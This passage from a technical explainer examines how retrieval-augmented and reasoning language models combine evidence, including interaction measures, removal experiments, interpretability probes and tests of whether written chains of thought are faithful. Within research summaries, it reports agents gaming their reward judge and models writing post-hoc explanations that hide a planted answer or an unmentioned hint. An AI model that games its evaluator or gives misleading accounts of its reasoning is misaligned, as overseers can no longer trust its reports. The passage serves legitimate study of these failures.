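| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
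| Only the first matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither matters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A common way to divide credit is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could arrive. Two passages have only two orders, so the first passage's value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{first}) - v(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{second})\big]$$

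If both passages are needed, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 1, and if either passage is enough on its own, the reverse holds. Each passage has a value of ½ in both cases.

A linear fit like ContextCite's, applied to all four inputs without the penalty, also gives each passage a slope of ½ in both situations. The two fits differ only in their starting value (−0.25 if both passages are needed, 0.25 if either suffices) and in the direction of their errors, and a list of scores includes neither.

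| Situation | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | +1 |
| Either suffices | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| Only the first matters | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Neither matters | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out does distinguish the first two rows, but it can't tell interchangeable passages from ignored ones. The last column fills this gap. It measures how much the effect of one passage depends on whether the other is present:

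$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{none})$$

A positive interaction means that the passages do more together than their separate effects would suggest, and a negative one means that they overlap.

The measured interaction depends on the scale, however. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.1 with no passages, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 in probabilities, but zero in log-probabilities, which leave-one-out uses, because each passage triples the probability whether or not the other is there.

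The interaction between two passages also depends on the rest of the input. If an answer needs three passages, any two of them have an interaction of +1 when the third is present and 0 when it is missing. Ten passages make 45 pairs and 1,024 possible inputs, so testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute.

Even a full set of results does not show which operation the model performed. For example, a careful model might decline to answer whenever the statements don't settle the question. To say who arrived first, it would need both statements, so its results would be 0, 0, 0 and 1 and the interaction would be +1. It would produce the same four numbers if asked who arrived last or who came in between.

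### Removing one supporting passage or both

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, measured such effects on HotpotQA and on 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. A keyword search supplied five passages for each question, and the model returned an answer and a list of passages marked as used. The researchers then removed one passage, replaced it with an unhelpful one or added a second copy of it. Where possible, they chose a passage that was on the model's list and came from a supporting article.

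| Questions and model | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B | 54.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 51.0% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 | 69.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% |

The percentages are the share of questions answered correctly. In a separate run without any passages, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so removing a single passage eliminated most of the benefit of retrieval. This could mean the model needed both passages together, or that only the removed passage mattered. Distinguishing between these explanations requires another run that removes only the other passage.

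Jain and Vedam tested the effect of removing supporting passages on 51 HotpotQA questions, using only Qwen-3 8B. Removing one passage lowered the answer's F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. They conclude that the passages interact and that testing them one at a time can understate a model's dependence on passages that are "jointly necessary".

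The first half of this conclusion is plausible. If the two effects added up, the loss from removing both passages would be 0.205 + 0.186 = 0.391. The actual loss is 0.102 larger, though the paper gives no margin of error for this difference, and 51 questions is a small sample.

But the interaction is negative (−0.102), meaning that removing both passages causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. This is expected when either passage is enough to support the answer, not when both are needed. When an answer needs both, removing either one already does all the damage, so the joint loss is smaller than the sum.

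Jain and Vedam's criterion doesn't separate these cases. They count a question as showing non-additive interaction if the joint loss exceeds the larger of the two single losses, which happened for 19.6% of questions. Single losses of 0.2 and 0.3 with a joint loss of 0.5 would meet this criterion, even though the effects are additive. An answer that needed both passages would not meet it, because the joint loss would be no larger than either single loss.

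In 13.7% of cases, removing either item alone did no harm, but removing both made the model fail. One of these cases was a question about a series of novels, with supporting passages from the articles *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The model named the right series when only one article was missing, but a different series when both were. Jain and Vedam describe the question as requiring both articles and call the pattern complementary, but the model could evidently answer correctly with either one.

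The joint loss exceeded the larger single loss by only 0.046 on average, so the larger single loss averaged 0.447. Since the two single losses add up to 0.391, the smaller one averaged −0.056, so removing the less important passage slightly improved the answers. On most of these questions, then, the model seems to have depended mainly on one passage, although the dataset lists two as supporting the answer. An average can also hide a mixture of questions that need both passages and questions for which either suffices, because the two kinds move the average in opposite directions.

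### Right answers without joining the facts

Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions to require two paragraphs, but one is often enough. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) found that models could answer many of these questions without connecting the paragraphs. They call this disconnected reasoning.

One example is a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. The input includes one fact dating the start of the Cold War to 1947 and another dating India's independence to the same year. A reader would match the years. But if only one fact in the input mentions a country becoming independent at some date, a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began. It can separately find the only fact that mentions the Cold War and list both facts as evidence. The answer and the evidence listed would both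 be correct, although the model never compared the years.

Trivedi and colleagues test whether a model could have done this. They run it once without the first supporting fact and once without the second. Each run produces an answer, $a_1$ or $a_2$, with a confidence score $s$, and the test keeps the more confident answer:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a)$$

The researchers run the model twice, and neither run contains both supporting facts, so this procedure can't connect them. If the procedure still gives the right answer, the model didn't need to connect the facts. To test the model's list of supporting facts, they combine everything it listed in the two runs.

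XLNet, a large language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues attribute only 17.5 points of this to connecting facts, about as many as for a much simpler recurrent network. To check their test, they trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't connect facts across paragraphs. Its scores hardly changed under the test, as expected if the test measures reliance on connecting facts.

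Lists of evidence were even easier to produce this way. When the researchers trained XLNet directly on inputs with a supporting fact missing, its combined lists had an F1 of 91.2 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences. A procedure that never sees both facts together can therefore produce a nearly correct list of them.

The test measures what a model can do with incomplete input, and the model may behave differently when the input is complete. XLNet might match the years when both facts are present but guess when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the test unfairly penalises a model that already knows one of the facts and properly connects it to the other.

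Trivedi and colleagues therefore built a harder version of the dataset that also requires models to recognise when a supporting fact is missing. Each question appears once with all its evidence and again with different parts missing, and a model that misjudges any of these versions scores zero for the question. This lowered the score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. A high score on the harder version suggests that a model combines all the facts, but the researchers say the test does not cover how it combines them.

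A model can also use a shortcut to answer who arrived first, by always naming the first person in the first sentence. It will then answer "Ann" even if the sentence about Cy is missing. Changing "before" to "after" in both statements exposes this shortcut, because Cy is now first but the model still answers "Ann". Such edits are more informative than deletions because they keep the same items and change only the relation between them. However, each edit rules out only the shortcuts that give the wrong answer after that edit, and somebody has to think of those shortcuts first.

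### Looking for the middle term

Researchers can also look inside the model for the step that combines the items. They began with questions that models answer from parametric memory. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) prompted three sizes of Llama 2 with text such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model that works in two steps would first identify Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, and then recall his mother.

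For the first step, the researchers converted the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" into word probabilities. They checked whether the first part of Stevie Wonder's name was more likely there than in a prompt about a different song, such as "Thriller". It was for about 70% of prompts, compared with 50% by chance. For the second step, they altered the hidden state to strengthen the name and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions did so in about 60% of cases.

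The two effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. But unrelated effects that occur in 70% and 60% of cases would coincide in 42% of them, so the average gives no reason to think that one step feeds the other. The evidence is better for particular kinds of question, since both effects appeared more than 80% of the time for up to 23% of the 52 kinds tested.

Shortcuts are a problem here too. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) warns that a model can answer such a question without combining any facts if its training data often mention the question's subject together with the answer. Facts are harder to delete from a model's weights than from a prompt, so Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, deleted part of the question instead. For example, they excluded "The spouse of the performer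 of Imagine is" if the model completed either "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is" with Yoko Ono. For the smallest Llama 2 model, this removed about 11,400 of 82,020 questions.

Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to find the bridge entity, John Lennon. They copied the hidden state at the word "Imagine" into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what that state represents. Across six models, the description named the bridge entity for 41% to 78% of questions, usually when the hidden state came from an early layer. For questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 of 32 on average, and the answer first appeared at layer 13.5, in the hidden state at the end of the question.

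That order fits a two-step computation, but the presence of the bridge entity is a poor indicator of whether the computation succeeded. In Llama 3 8B, the entity was readable in 46% of both correctly and incorrectly answered cases, but it appeared about three layers later in the incorrect ones. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes identified the bridge entity only after the layers that could have used it.

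The researchers tested this idea by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to process it. For up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly, at least one copy produced the right answer. This shows that the model often had the information it needed, but the researchers tried many pairs of layers, so one would sometimes succeed by luck. The test also doesn't show which operation the extra layers performed.

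In longer chains of reasoning, the final answer can become readable in earlier layers than the first bridge entity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to a four-hop question became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name at layer 5.6. They found no such inversion for two-hop questions. They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once and that later layers select among them. They note that Patchscopes is unreliable in the early layers, but the inversion remained when they filtered out doubtful readings.

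Other researchers have tried to assign the two steps to particular attention heads. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) intervened on individual heads in 100 multi-hop cases and separately measured how far each one restored the bridge entity and the answer. It reports that some heads mainly affected the bridge entity, others mainly affected the answer, and many affected both. The heads for the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers. So the steps are partly separate, but the model can't simply be divided into a part for each.

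A more selective design compares questions in which the model has to infer the bridge entity with questions that name it. A head that carries the bridge entity to the answer should matter only when the model has to infer it. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) used this comparison in five languages. The researchers chose a threshold at which 3% to 4% of heads would qualify in all five, so that percentage isn't itself a finding. For some heads, they also checked whether the hidden state contained the bridge entity, and in one case a vector from a Korean question made the model write "Australia" in English. But they took that vector from the whole layer, so the test doesn't show that the head put the name there.

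### Two mechanisms for the same statements

If researchers invent the facts in a prompt, the model can't have learned the answer in training. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a tiny model on such a task and worked out what it did in every layer. Each input contains five chains of two statements, such as A→B and B→C, in mixed order. The input ends with the first symbol of one chain, and the model has to give that chain's last symbol, so the right answer after A is C. The symbols are shuffled for every input.

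The model has three layers with one attention head each. During training it used two mechanisms, one after the other. In both, the first layer copies the first symbol of each statement into the vector at the second symbol, so the vector at B in A→B also contains A.

After about 400 training steps, the model chose more or less at random among the last symbols of five chains. In the second layer, the second symbol of each statement collected all the first symbols that had come before it. In the third layer, the final position attended equally to the second symbols of all the statements, which raised those symbols' scores and lowered the scores of the symbols they had collected. In the chain A→B, B→C, B's score rose because B ended the first statement and fell because it started the second, and these effects cancelled out. C's score only rose, as did the scores of the last symbols in the other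 four chains.

After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the mechanism had changed. In the second layer, the final position, which holds A, now attended to B, the symbol whose copied partner was A, and copied B. In the third layer, it used B in the same way to find C. This is close to what the memory networks do with two hops.

If the input contains only one chain, both mechanisms give the right answer. According to Guo and colleagues, the guessing model would give it even without A→B, because C would be the only candidate. So a single correct answer doesn't show whether the model followed the chain, though adding other chains to the input does. Even perfect accuracy on any number of chains wouldn't show which mechanism the model used, because earlier theoretical work had described a third one that also solves the task and needs fewer layers for long chains. Guo and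 colleagues had to look inside their model to learn that it didn't use this third mechanism.

The researchers recovered almost all of this model's computation. Skipping all the feed-forward layers hardly affected accuracy, so the attention patterns and the vectors copied through them could account for the model's answers. The researchers also simulated the second mechanism alone, using three adjustable numbers. The simulation skipped the guessing phase but showed the same sudden improvement, which supports their explanation of it.

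There is much less evidence about large models. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B chains of statements with made-up names, such as one statement placing a species in a genus and another placing that genus in a family. Adding one irrelevant chain halved the probability of the right answer. With more irrelevant chains, the right answer was about as likely as the average wrong one. After further training on 1,000 examples with one irrelevant chain, the model usually gave the right answer with as many as four irrelevant chains.

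The researchers conclude that Llama 2 first guessed as the small model did and then learned to follow the chain. The probabilities fit this explanation, but they measure only the output, and a network with many more layers and heads could produce the same pattern in other ways. Llama 2 is also an old model. The result is still a useful warning, because a question with one relevant chain in the prompt would have made the model seem able to join two statements.

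### Swapping the middle term

Replacing a bridge entity in a hidden state with another can show that the model uses it, whereas reading the entity from the state shows only that the information is there. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tried this kind of replacement on models trained to reason in a series of hidden vectors before answering. The researchers paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results, and therefore different answers, then copied the hidden state from one problem into the other.

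At the first three positions in the series, the model switched to the other problem's answer in 90.1%, 80.1% and 71.5% of cases. By the sixth, it did so in 0.5%. These switches are stronger evidence than a change in accuracy would be, because damaging a vector can make an answer wrong for many reasons but would rarely produce the one answer that follows from the other intermediate result. The drop also shows where in the series the step happens, since later positions no longer carried the intermediate result to the answer.

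Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, made a similar exchange with facts in a prompt. Their questions need two to six lookups among statements about made-up names, and the model writes down the name it finds at each step. Suppose the statements are:

- The friend of Dax is Wug.
- The boss of Wug is Fep.
- The boss of Tiv is Zor.

Asked for the boss of Dax's friend, the model should find Wug and answer "Fep". If the researchers replace the hidden vectors for "Wug" with vectors for "Tiv", a model that uses the name for the next lookup should answer "Zor". (The names here are invented for illustration.)

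Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of 851 such swaps, compared with 11.3% when the researchers put the same vectors in a random place. They also swapped the name's vectors inside the statement, before the model had written anything. This changed the answer as predicted in 83% of cases, so the model usually took the middle term from the statement and used it to find the next one. The swaps worked only in the early and middle layers. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane note that replacing a vector in an early layer is partly the same as replacing the word itself, so the experiment provides less evidence about how the later layers use it.

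These swaps reveal the order of the lookups and the name passed between them, which a list of items does not show. They suit chains, where each step produces a name that the next one needs. But to find out whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, a model has to compare two facts that it can look up independently. Suppose a researcher swapped the vectors for one man's nationality from American to French and the answer changed from "yes" to "no". The model might have compared the nationalities, or it might answer "yes" only when both men are American. Making both men French would distinguish these rules, because only the first would give "yes".

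## Do written reasoning steps show how the items were combined?

A list of evidence does not show the order in which a model combined the items or what it concluded at each step. Many current models write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before answering, which seems to supply this information. For example, a model asked who arrived first might write that Ann came before Bo and Bo came before Cy, so Ann was first. If the model reached its answer this way, the text shows how it combined the items, which attention weights and removal scores do not. But a model can also write such reasoning for an answer it would have given without it.

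### The record a search agent leaves

Search-R1, one of the agents whose citations Khan and Bhuyan tested, writes its reasoning between searches. Its prompt instructs it to reason every time it gets new information. If it finds that information is missing, it can query a search engine, reason about the passages that come back, and search again. At the end it writes a short answer. Tags separate the thoughts, queries, retrieved passages and answer, so a program can examine each one.

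In an invented trace for the Opera House question, the agent might first write that it needs the architect's name, then search for it. After reading about Utzon, it would write that it now needs his country, search for "Jørn Utzon nationality" and read that he came from Denmark.

The second query is useful evidence because it is all the search engine receives. The agent must have had Utzon's name when it wrote the query, and the passages it got back depended on that name. By contrast, a model given all the passages in one prompt can identify Utzon without writing anything down. However, the agent may already have known his name, or even the final answer, from training.

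### Checking the links between the steps

In 2025, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, proposed checking such a trace at three links:

- From retrieved text to thought, the reasoning should be a valid summary of the new passages or a valid deduction from them. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both texts and passes or fails each pair.
- From thought to query, the agent should search for what its reasoning says it needs. The same judge decides this, and an entailment model gives a second opinion.
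- From thought to answer, the last thought should support the answer. The main check is whether the words of the answer appear in that thought.

The table shows results for four 7-billion-parameter agents on HotpotQA. DeSA is another search agent, and the second version of Search-R1 also earned a reward in training for following the required format.

| Agent | Correct answers | Text to thought | Thought to query | Thought to answer |
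|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 56.4% | 81.7% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1, format reward | 43.6% | 23.6% | 82.7% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 58.6% | 80.8% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 16.0% | 25.6% | 48.5% |

The agents are within three points of one another in accuracy, but their traces differ greatly. The version with the format reward often issued its next query without discussing the passages it had just read. It also tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer, so its last thought was usually a plan for another search. It was right slightly more often than ordinary Search-R1, but its traces contain very little about how it got from the passages to the answer.

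The link from retrieved text to thought matters most for seeing how an agent combined its evidence. Even the best agent tested failed on this link about two times in five. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which Search-R1 had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The search returned a biography of the banker Walter Sachs, where the agent could read that he was born to Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman and became a partner at Goldman Sachs. The agent wrote that there was no information about her husband and his title. It then wrote that it would try a different approach, but sent the same query again and answered "partner".

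The passage names Samuel Sachs but gives no title for him, so it contained only part of the information needed, although Zhou and colleagues say it contained all of it. "Partner" describes Walter, the couple's son. The agent may have taken the word from the sentence about Walter and wrongly applied it to Samuel, but this does not appear in any step of the trace. Someone who read only the thoughts would conclude that the agent had found nothing.

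### What the link scores leave open

All three scores compare pieces of text. None tests whether changing a thought changes the answer, so a trace can pass every check even if the agent knew the answer before its first search.

The checks are also lenient about the reasoning itself. If an agent wrote "The Opera House opened in 1973, so its architect came from Denmark" and then answered "Denmark", it would pass the check on the link from thought to answer, because the word appears in the thought. An entailment model is stricter, but often too strict with short answers. By that measure, only 46.1% of Search-R1's answers on HotpotQA followed from the last thought, compared with 77.4% by matching words. Zhou and colleagues define the link from retrieved text to thought as requiring a valid deduction, but they instruct the judge to check only whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information",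 so an agent that draws the wrong conclusion from a passage could still pass.

Changing the evidence and watching the trace is a more direct test. Jain and Vedam did this in their removal experiments, with a score for how far the visible record moved:

$$D = 0.5\,d_E + 0.3\,d_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,|c - c'|$$

Here $d_E$ measures how little the old and new lists of used passages overlap, $d_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise, and the last term is the change in the model's stated confidence. Removing or replacing a passage gave an average of 0.61 to 0.63 on HotpotQA with Qwen-3 8B, and the trace often changed even when the answer stayed the same.

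Part of that movement is automatic, because the model can't list a passage that the researchers have deleted. If it first listed passages A and B, and they delete A but nothing else in its output changes, the two lists share one passage out of two, so $d_E$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. If A was the only passage listed, the score is at least 0.5. The formula also ignores the brief rationale the model wrote for each answer, so a large score doesn't show that the stated reasons followed the evidence.

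### Rewarding agents for better traces

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of Search-R1 with extra rewards for two of the links. Using the retrieved text had a weight of 0.05 and supporting the answer had a weight of 0.02, compared with 1 for a correct answer. They did not reward the link from thought to query because the agents already did well on it. Claude was too slow and expensive to judge every trace during training, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 labelled examples to imitate its judgements. This smaller judge agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 test cases.

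The table gives averages over seven question sets for the version that rewarded only the use of retrieved text.

| Training | Correct answers | Text to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Extra reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% | Not reported |
| Extra reward after the first pass through the data | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |

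In the last row, both the traces and the answers improved, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that rewarding the reasoning helps performance. But the middle row has the highest score for using the evidence and almost no gain in accuracy, which they attribute to the agent learning to score well with the judge. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the last row's version gained 4.2 points in accuracy, while its score for using retrieved text rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%, so better use of evidence, at least as the judge measures it, can't explain that gain.

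The judge that supplied the reward in training also scored the traces afterwards. Its scores agree well with people's on ordinary traces, but training pushes an agent towards whatever the judge scores highly, including traces it scores highly by mistake. An independent judge, or a test in which someone alters the passages, would better show whether the agent now relies on what it reads. These runs also need a lot of computing power. Zhou and colleagues used 32 large graphics processors and report that a single run takes several days.

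### Two sources of an answer

An agent that writes down its reasoning can still answer from its parametric memory. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure to what extent answers follow the written reasoning or come directly from memory. "Retrieval" in their title means recall from the model's weights, and their questions came without passages. They tested eleven large reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Some had learned this by imitating another model's reasoning, and others mainly by reinforcement learning.

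To influence the reasoning, they let a model answer a question, then added a misleading sentence to its chain of thought, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and had it answer again. To influence the memory, they briefly trained the model to associate the question with a wrong answer, then had it reason and answer from scratch. They also combined the two interventions, using either the same wrong answer for both or a different one for each. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended wrong answer on 400 questions with free-form answers.

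| Model | Cue in the reasoning | Planted memory | Both, same answer | In conflict: cue wins | In conflict: memory wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3% | 32.0% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 35.2% | 9.5% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

Each intervention works on its own, so both the written text and the memory can determine an answer. It is harder to tell which has more influence when they conflict. R1-Qwen-7B gave the planted answer 55.2% of the time when a cue opposed it, but only 29.2% of the time when there was no cue. This is probably because the model wrote its own reasoning in the memory test, which could lead it to a different answer, while in the conflict test it was given its earlier reasoning and only had to answer.

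Wang and colleagues also tracked how the planted and right answers competed within individual chains of thought. They split the text into steps and checked after each one which answer the model favored. In some cases the model favored the planted answer at first but switched to the right one as the reasoning went on. In others it favored the planted answer throughout. Switching partway through is good evidence that the reasoning affected the final answer.

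In R1-Llama-8B, the choice between the two sources seems to depend on a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers took maths and logic questions on which the planted memory had changed the model's answer and reset the most informative 5% of heads to their values in the unaltered model. This restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads.

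### Reasons for a planted answer

The memory experiment also produces chains of thought whose origin is known. One question asks which right of employees a dense network of occupational health, safety and environmental regulations now protects. Before the intervention, R1-Llama-8B reasoned its way to "healthy and safe working conditions". The researchers then trained it to answer "work-life balance". The model again went through the options one by one, noted that healthy and safe conditions were a strong candidate, and chose work-life balance as the more modern concern. Its reasoning contained no sign of this training.

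Wang and colleagues call this post-hoc explanation, and found it more often in the models trained by imitation and in smaller models. It is the same problem as a post-rationalised citation, except that the model supplies an argument instead of a document.

Some of their examples are less clear. Asked where the Krebs cycle takes place in a cell, another altered model wrote that most of its reactions happen in the space between the mitochondrion's membranes, and gave a matching answer. That is false, but it may accurately describe what the model now "remembered". A question that needs only one fact requires little reasoning, so a chain of thought that recalls the fact and repeats it isn't necessarily a made-up explanation. The workplace example is better evidence because the model's argument goes against the wording of the question.

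The researchers also tried to reduce the model's use of memory as a shortcut by alternating reinforcement learning with steps that make memorised answers less likely. On maths and logic questions, this method raised R1-Llama-8B's accuracy from 72.5% to 89.1%, compared with 86.9% for reinforcement learning alone. Its responses were about a quarter longer than the original model's.

On R1-Qwen-7B the results are mixed. Ordinary reinforcement learning was slightly more accurate than the new training (93.2% against 92.4%), and planted memories succeeded more often after the new training (20.1% of cases) than before it (5.9%). The paper reports that the method cut the overall success of the two interventions by 60.4%, but its figures show a fall from 82.1% to 49.6%, which is a cut of 39.6%.

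### Steps an answer needs and steps it doesn't

Doubts about written reasoning are older than these models. As *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. That same year, Lanham and colleagues found signs that larger models' reasoning may be especially unreliable as an account of how they reached an answer. Later work found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, but that on easier questions a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

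This suggests that written steps are part of the computation when a model needs them to reach the answer, as when it can't multiply two large numbers in one go and has to write down partial results and read them back. A model that has already learned that Utzon was Danish doesn't need a written step to identify the architect.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) separates three cases. In genuine reasoning, writing the steps improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In what it calls scaffolding, writing steps helps a great deal, but the individual steps are interchangeable. In decoration, writing steps doesn't improve accuracy and individual steps don't matter. Across 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time, although the text looked like real medical reasoning.

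That figure has the same weakness as leave-one-out with duplicated passages, because a chain of thought often repeats an earlier conclusion in a later step. The low figure still shows that no single sentence was indispensable, which is reason enough for a doctor not to assume that the answer depended on each step.

A whole-chain test, in which someone deletes or corrupts all of the reasoning, avoids this problem but creates another. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that such a test can't show how a model's dependence is spread over the steps. It proposes comparing the steps the model relies on with the steps that the text presents as support. Averaged over many questions, it expresses reliance as conditional mutual information. For an answer $A$, a step $S$ and the rest of the text $R$, this is

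$$I(A; S \mid R) = H(A \mid R) - H(A \mid S, R)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. If four answers are equally likely given the rest of the text and the step settles which one is right, the value is 2 bits. If the rest of the text already settles it, the value is zero. A step that reads "therefore" after three premises, while the model relies on only one of them, would count as a mismatch.

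Researchers also disagree about what it means when tampering doesn't change a model's answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* treats an answer that never changes when the steps are edited as a sign that the steps don't matter. Wang and colleagues treat resistance to a misleading cue as a sign of robust reasoning. Both readings can be right because the edits are different. A careful reasoner should ignore an unsupported remark about what an expert thinks but follow a changed intermediate result.

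So the edit has to change a result that later steps need. Suppose an agent has written that Utzon designed the Opera House, and its passages also say that Alvar Aalto came from Finland. If someone changes "Utzon" to "Aalto" in that thought and lets the agent continue, an answer of "Finland" shows that the agent uses the name in its own text for the next lookup. The hidden-state swaps by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used the same principle. If the answer stays "Denmark", the written step isn't controlling it, though the agent may have kept that answer because the edited thought contradicts a passage. A reader can't distinguish these agents from the original trace alone.

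### Limiting what each step can see

A different approach is to build the system so that a step can't draw on anything outside its stated premises. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, split each step into two calls to a language model. The first call sees the question $q$ and all the statements $C_t$ available so far, and selects a few of them. The second sees only the selected statements $s_t$ and writes what follows from them. That new statement $i_t$ joins the others, and the process repeats:

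$$s_t = \text{Select}(C_t, q), \qquad i_t = \text{Infer}(s_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \{i_t\}$$

The selecting model scores every statement in the store, because in early trials it made up facts when it could write freely. The system takes the highest-scoring statement and repeats this if a step needs more than one. This resembles the hops of the first memory networks, but the system also records a conclusion in words after each hop. In one story about animals, the system selected "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white" and inferred that lions are often white. It then combined this with "Greg is a lion" to infer that Greg is white.

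Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, trained models for each part and added a component that decides when to stop. One of their questions asks what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The store contains three statements:

1. A runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
2. Airports have runways for airplanes.
3. As the number of pathways increases, traffic congestion in that area usually decreases.

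| Step | Selected | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statements 1 and 2 | An airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. |
| 2 | The result of step 1 and statement 3 | As the number of runways at an airport increases, congestion usually decreases. |

A final call sees the last inference and the answer options, and picks "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

The design guarantees that statement 3 can't affect the text of step 1, because the model that wrote step 1 never received statement 3. An attention map of a long prompt can't guarantee this. The design also guarantees that every premise is either in the store or the result of an earlier step, which Creswell and Shanahan call a connected trace. A person who finds a bad inference can replace it and rerun the steps after it, as Creswell and colleagues suggest.

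It doesn't guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose the system had skipped step 1 and selected only statements 1 and 3. The second model might still write about runways "at an airport", using its weights to supply the link that statement 2 was there to provide. Hiding the question from this model makes this less likely, since the model then has no information about which conclusion would be useful, but Creswell and Shanahan accept that they can't rule it out. To check for this, an auditor could change "decreases" to "increases" in statement 3. The conclusion should reverse if the model works from its premises, but may not if it relies on common knowledge.

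The trace also does not show why the model selected the statements it did. The selecting model receives the question and the whole store, so it could already favour an answer and choose statements that lead to it.

### Proofs that didn't need their facts

Systems that write a whole proof at once can more easily include steps that don't follow from the evidence. Creswell and Shanahan compared their system with a model of the same size trained to write a full proof and then an answer, and with EntailmentWriter, an earlier system that produces entailment trees. In such a tree, the leaves are facts, the branching points are intermediate conclusions and the root is the final conclusion. The runway example is a tree with three leaves. EntailmentWriter receives the final conclusion along with the facts and has to connect them. On a set of logic puzzles, its last step often helped to answer the question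 but did not follow from the statements it had selected.

The researchers then removed the facts from these puzzles, leaving only the rules, which made a valid proof impossible. Every puzzle asks whether a statement is true, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| System | With the facts | Without the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| Full proof, then answer | 65.5% | 61.2% |
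| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 53.5% | 53.4% |

The model that wrote a full proof lost only four points when the facts its proofs should depend on were missing. Its answers evidently came mostly from something else, perhaps from matching words between the rules and the question. Selection-Inference fell below 50% because it can return "Unknown", which it correctly did in 69.7% of cases.

A similar test on school science questions is less conclusive. Given statements from an unrelated question, Selection-Inference was right 9.4% of the time, the full-proof model 30.0% and EntailmentWriter 23.0%. Guessing among four options, as in the runway question, would give 25%, so the full-proof model and EntailmentWriter may have guessed where Selection-Inference gave no answer.

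### Accuracy and cost of restricted steps

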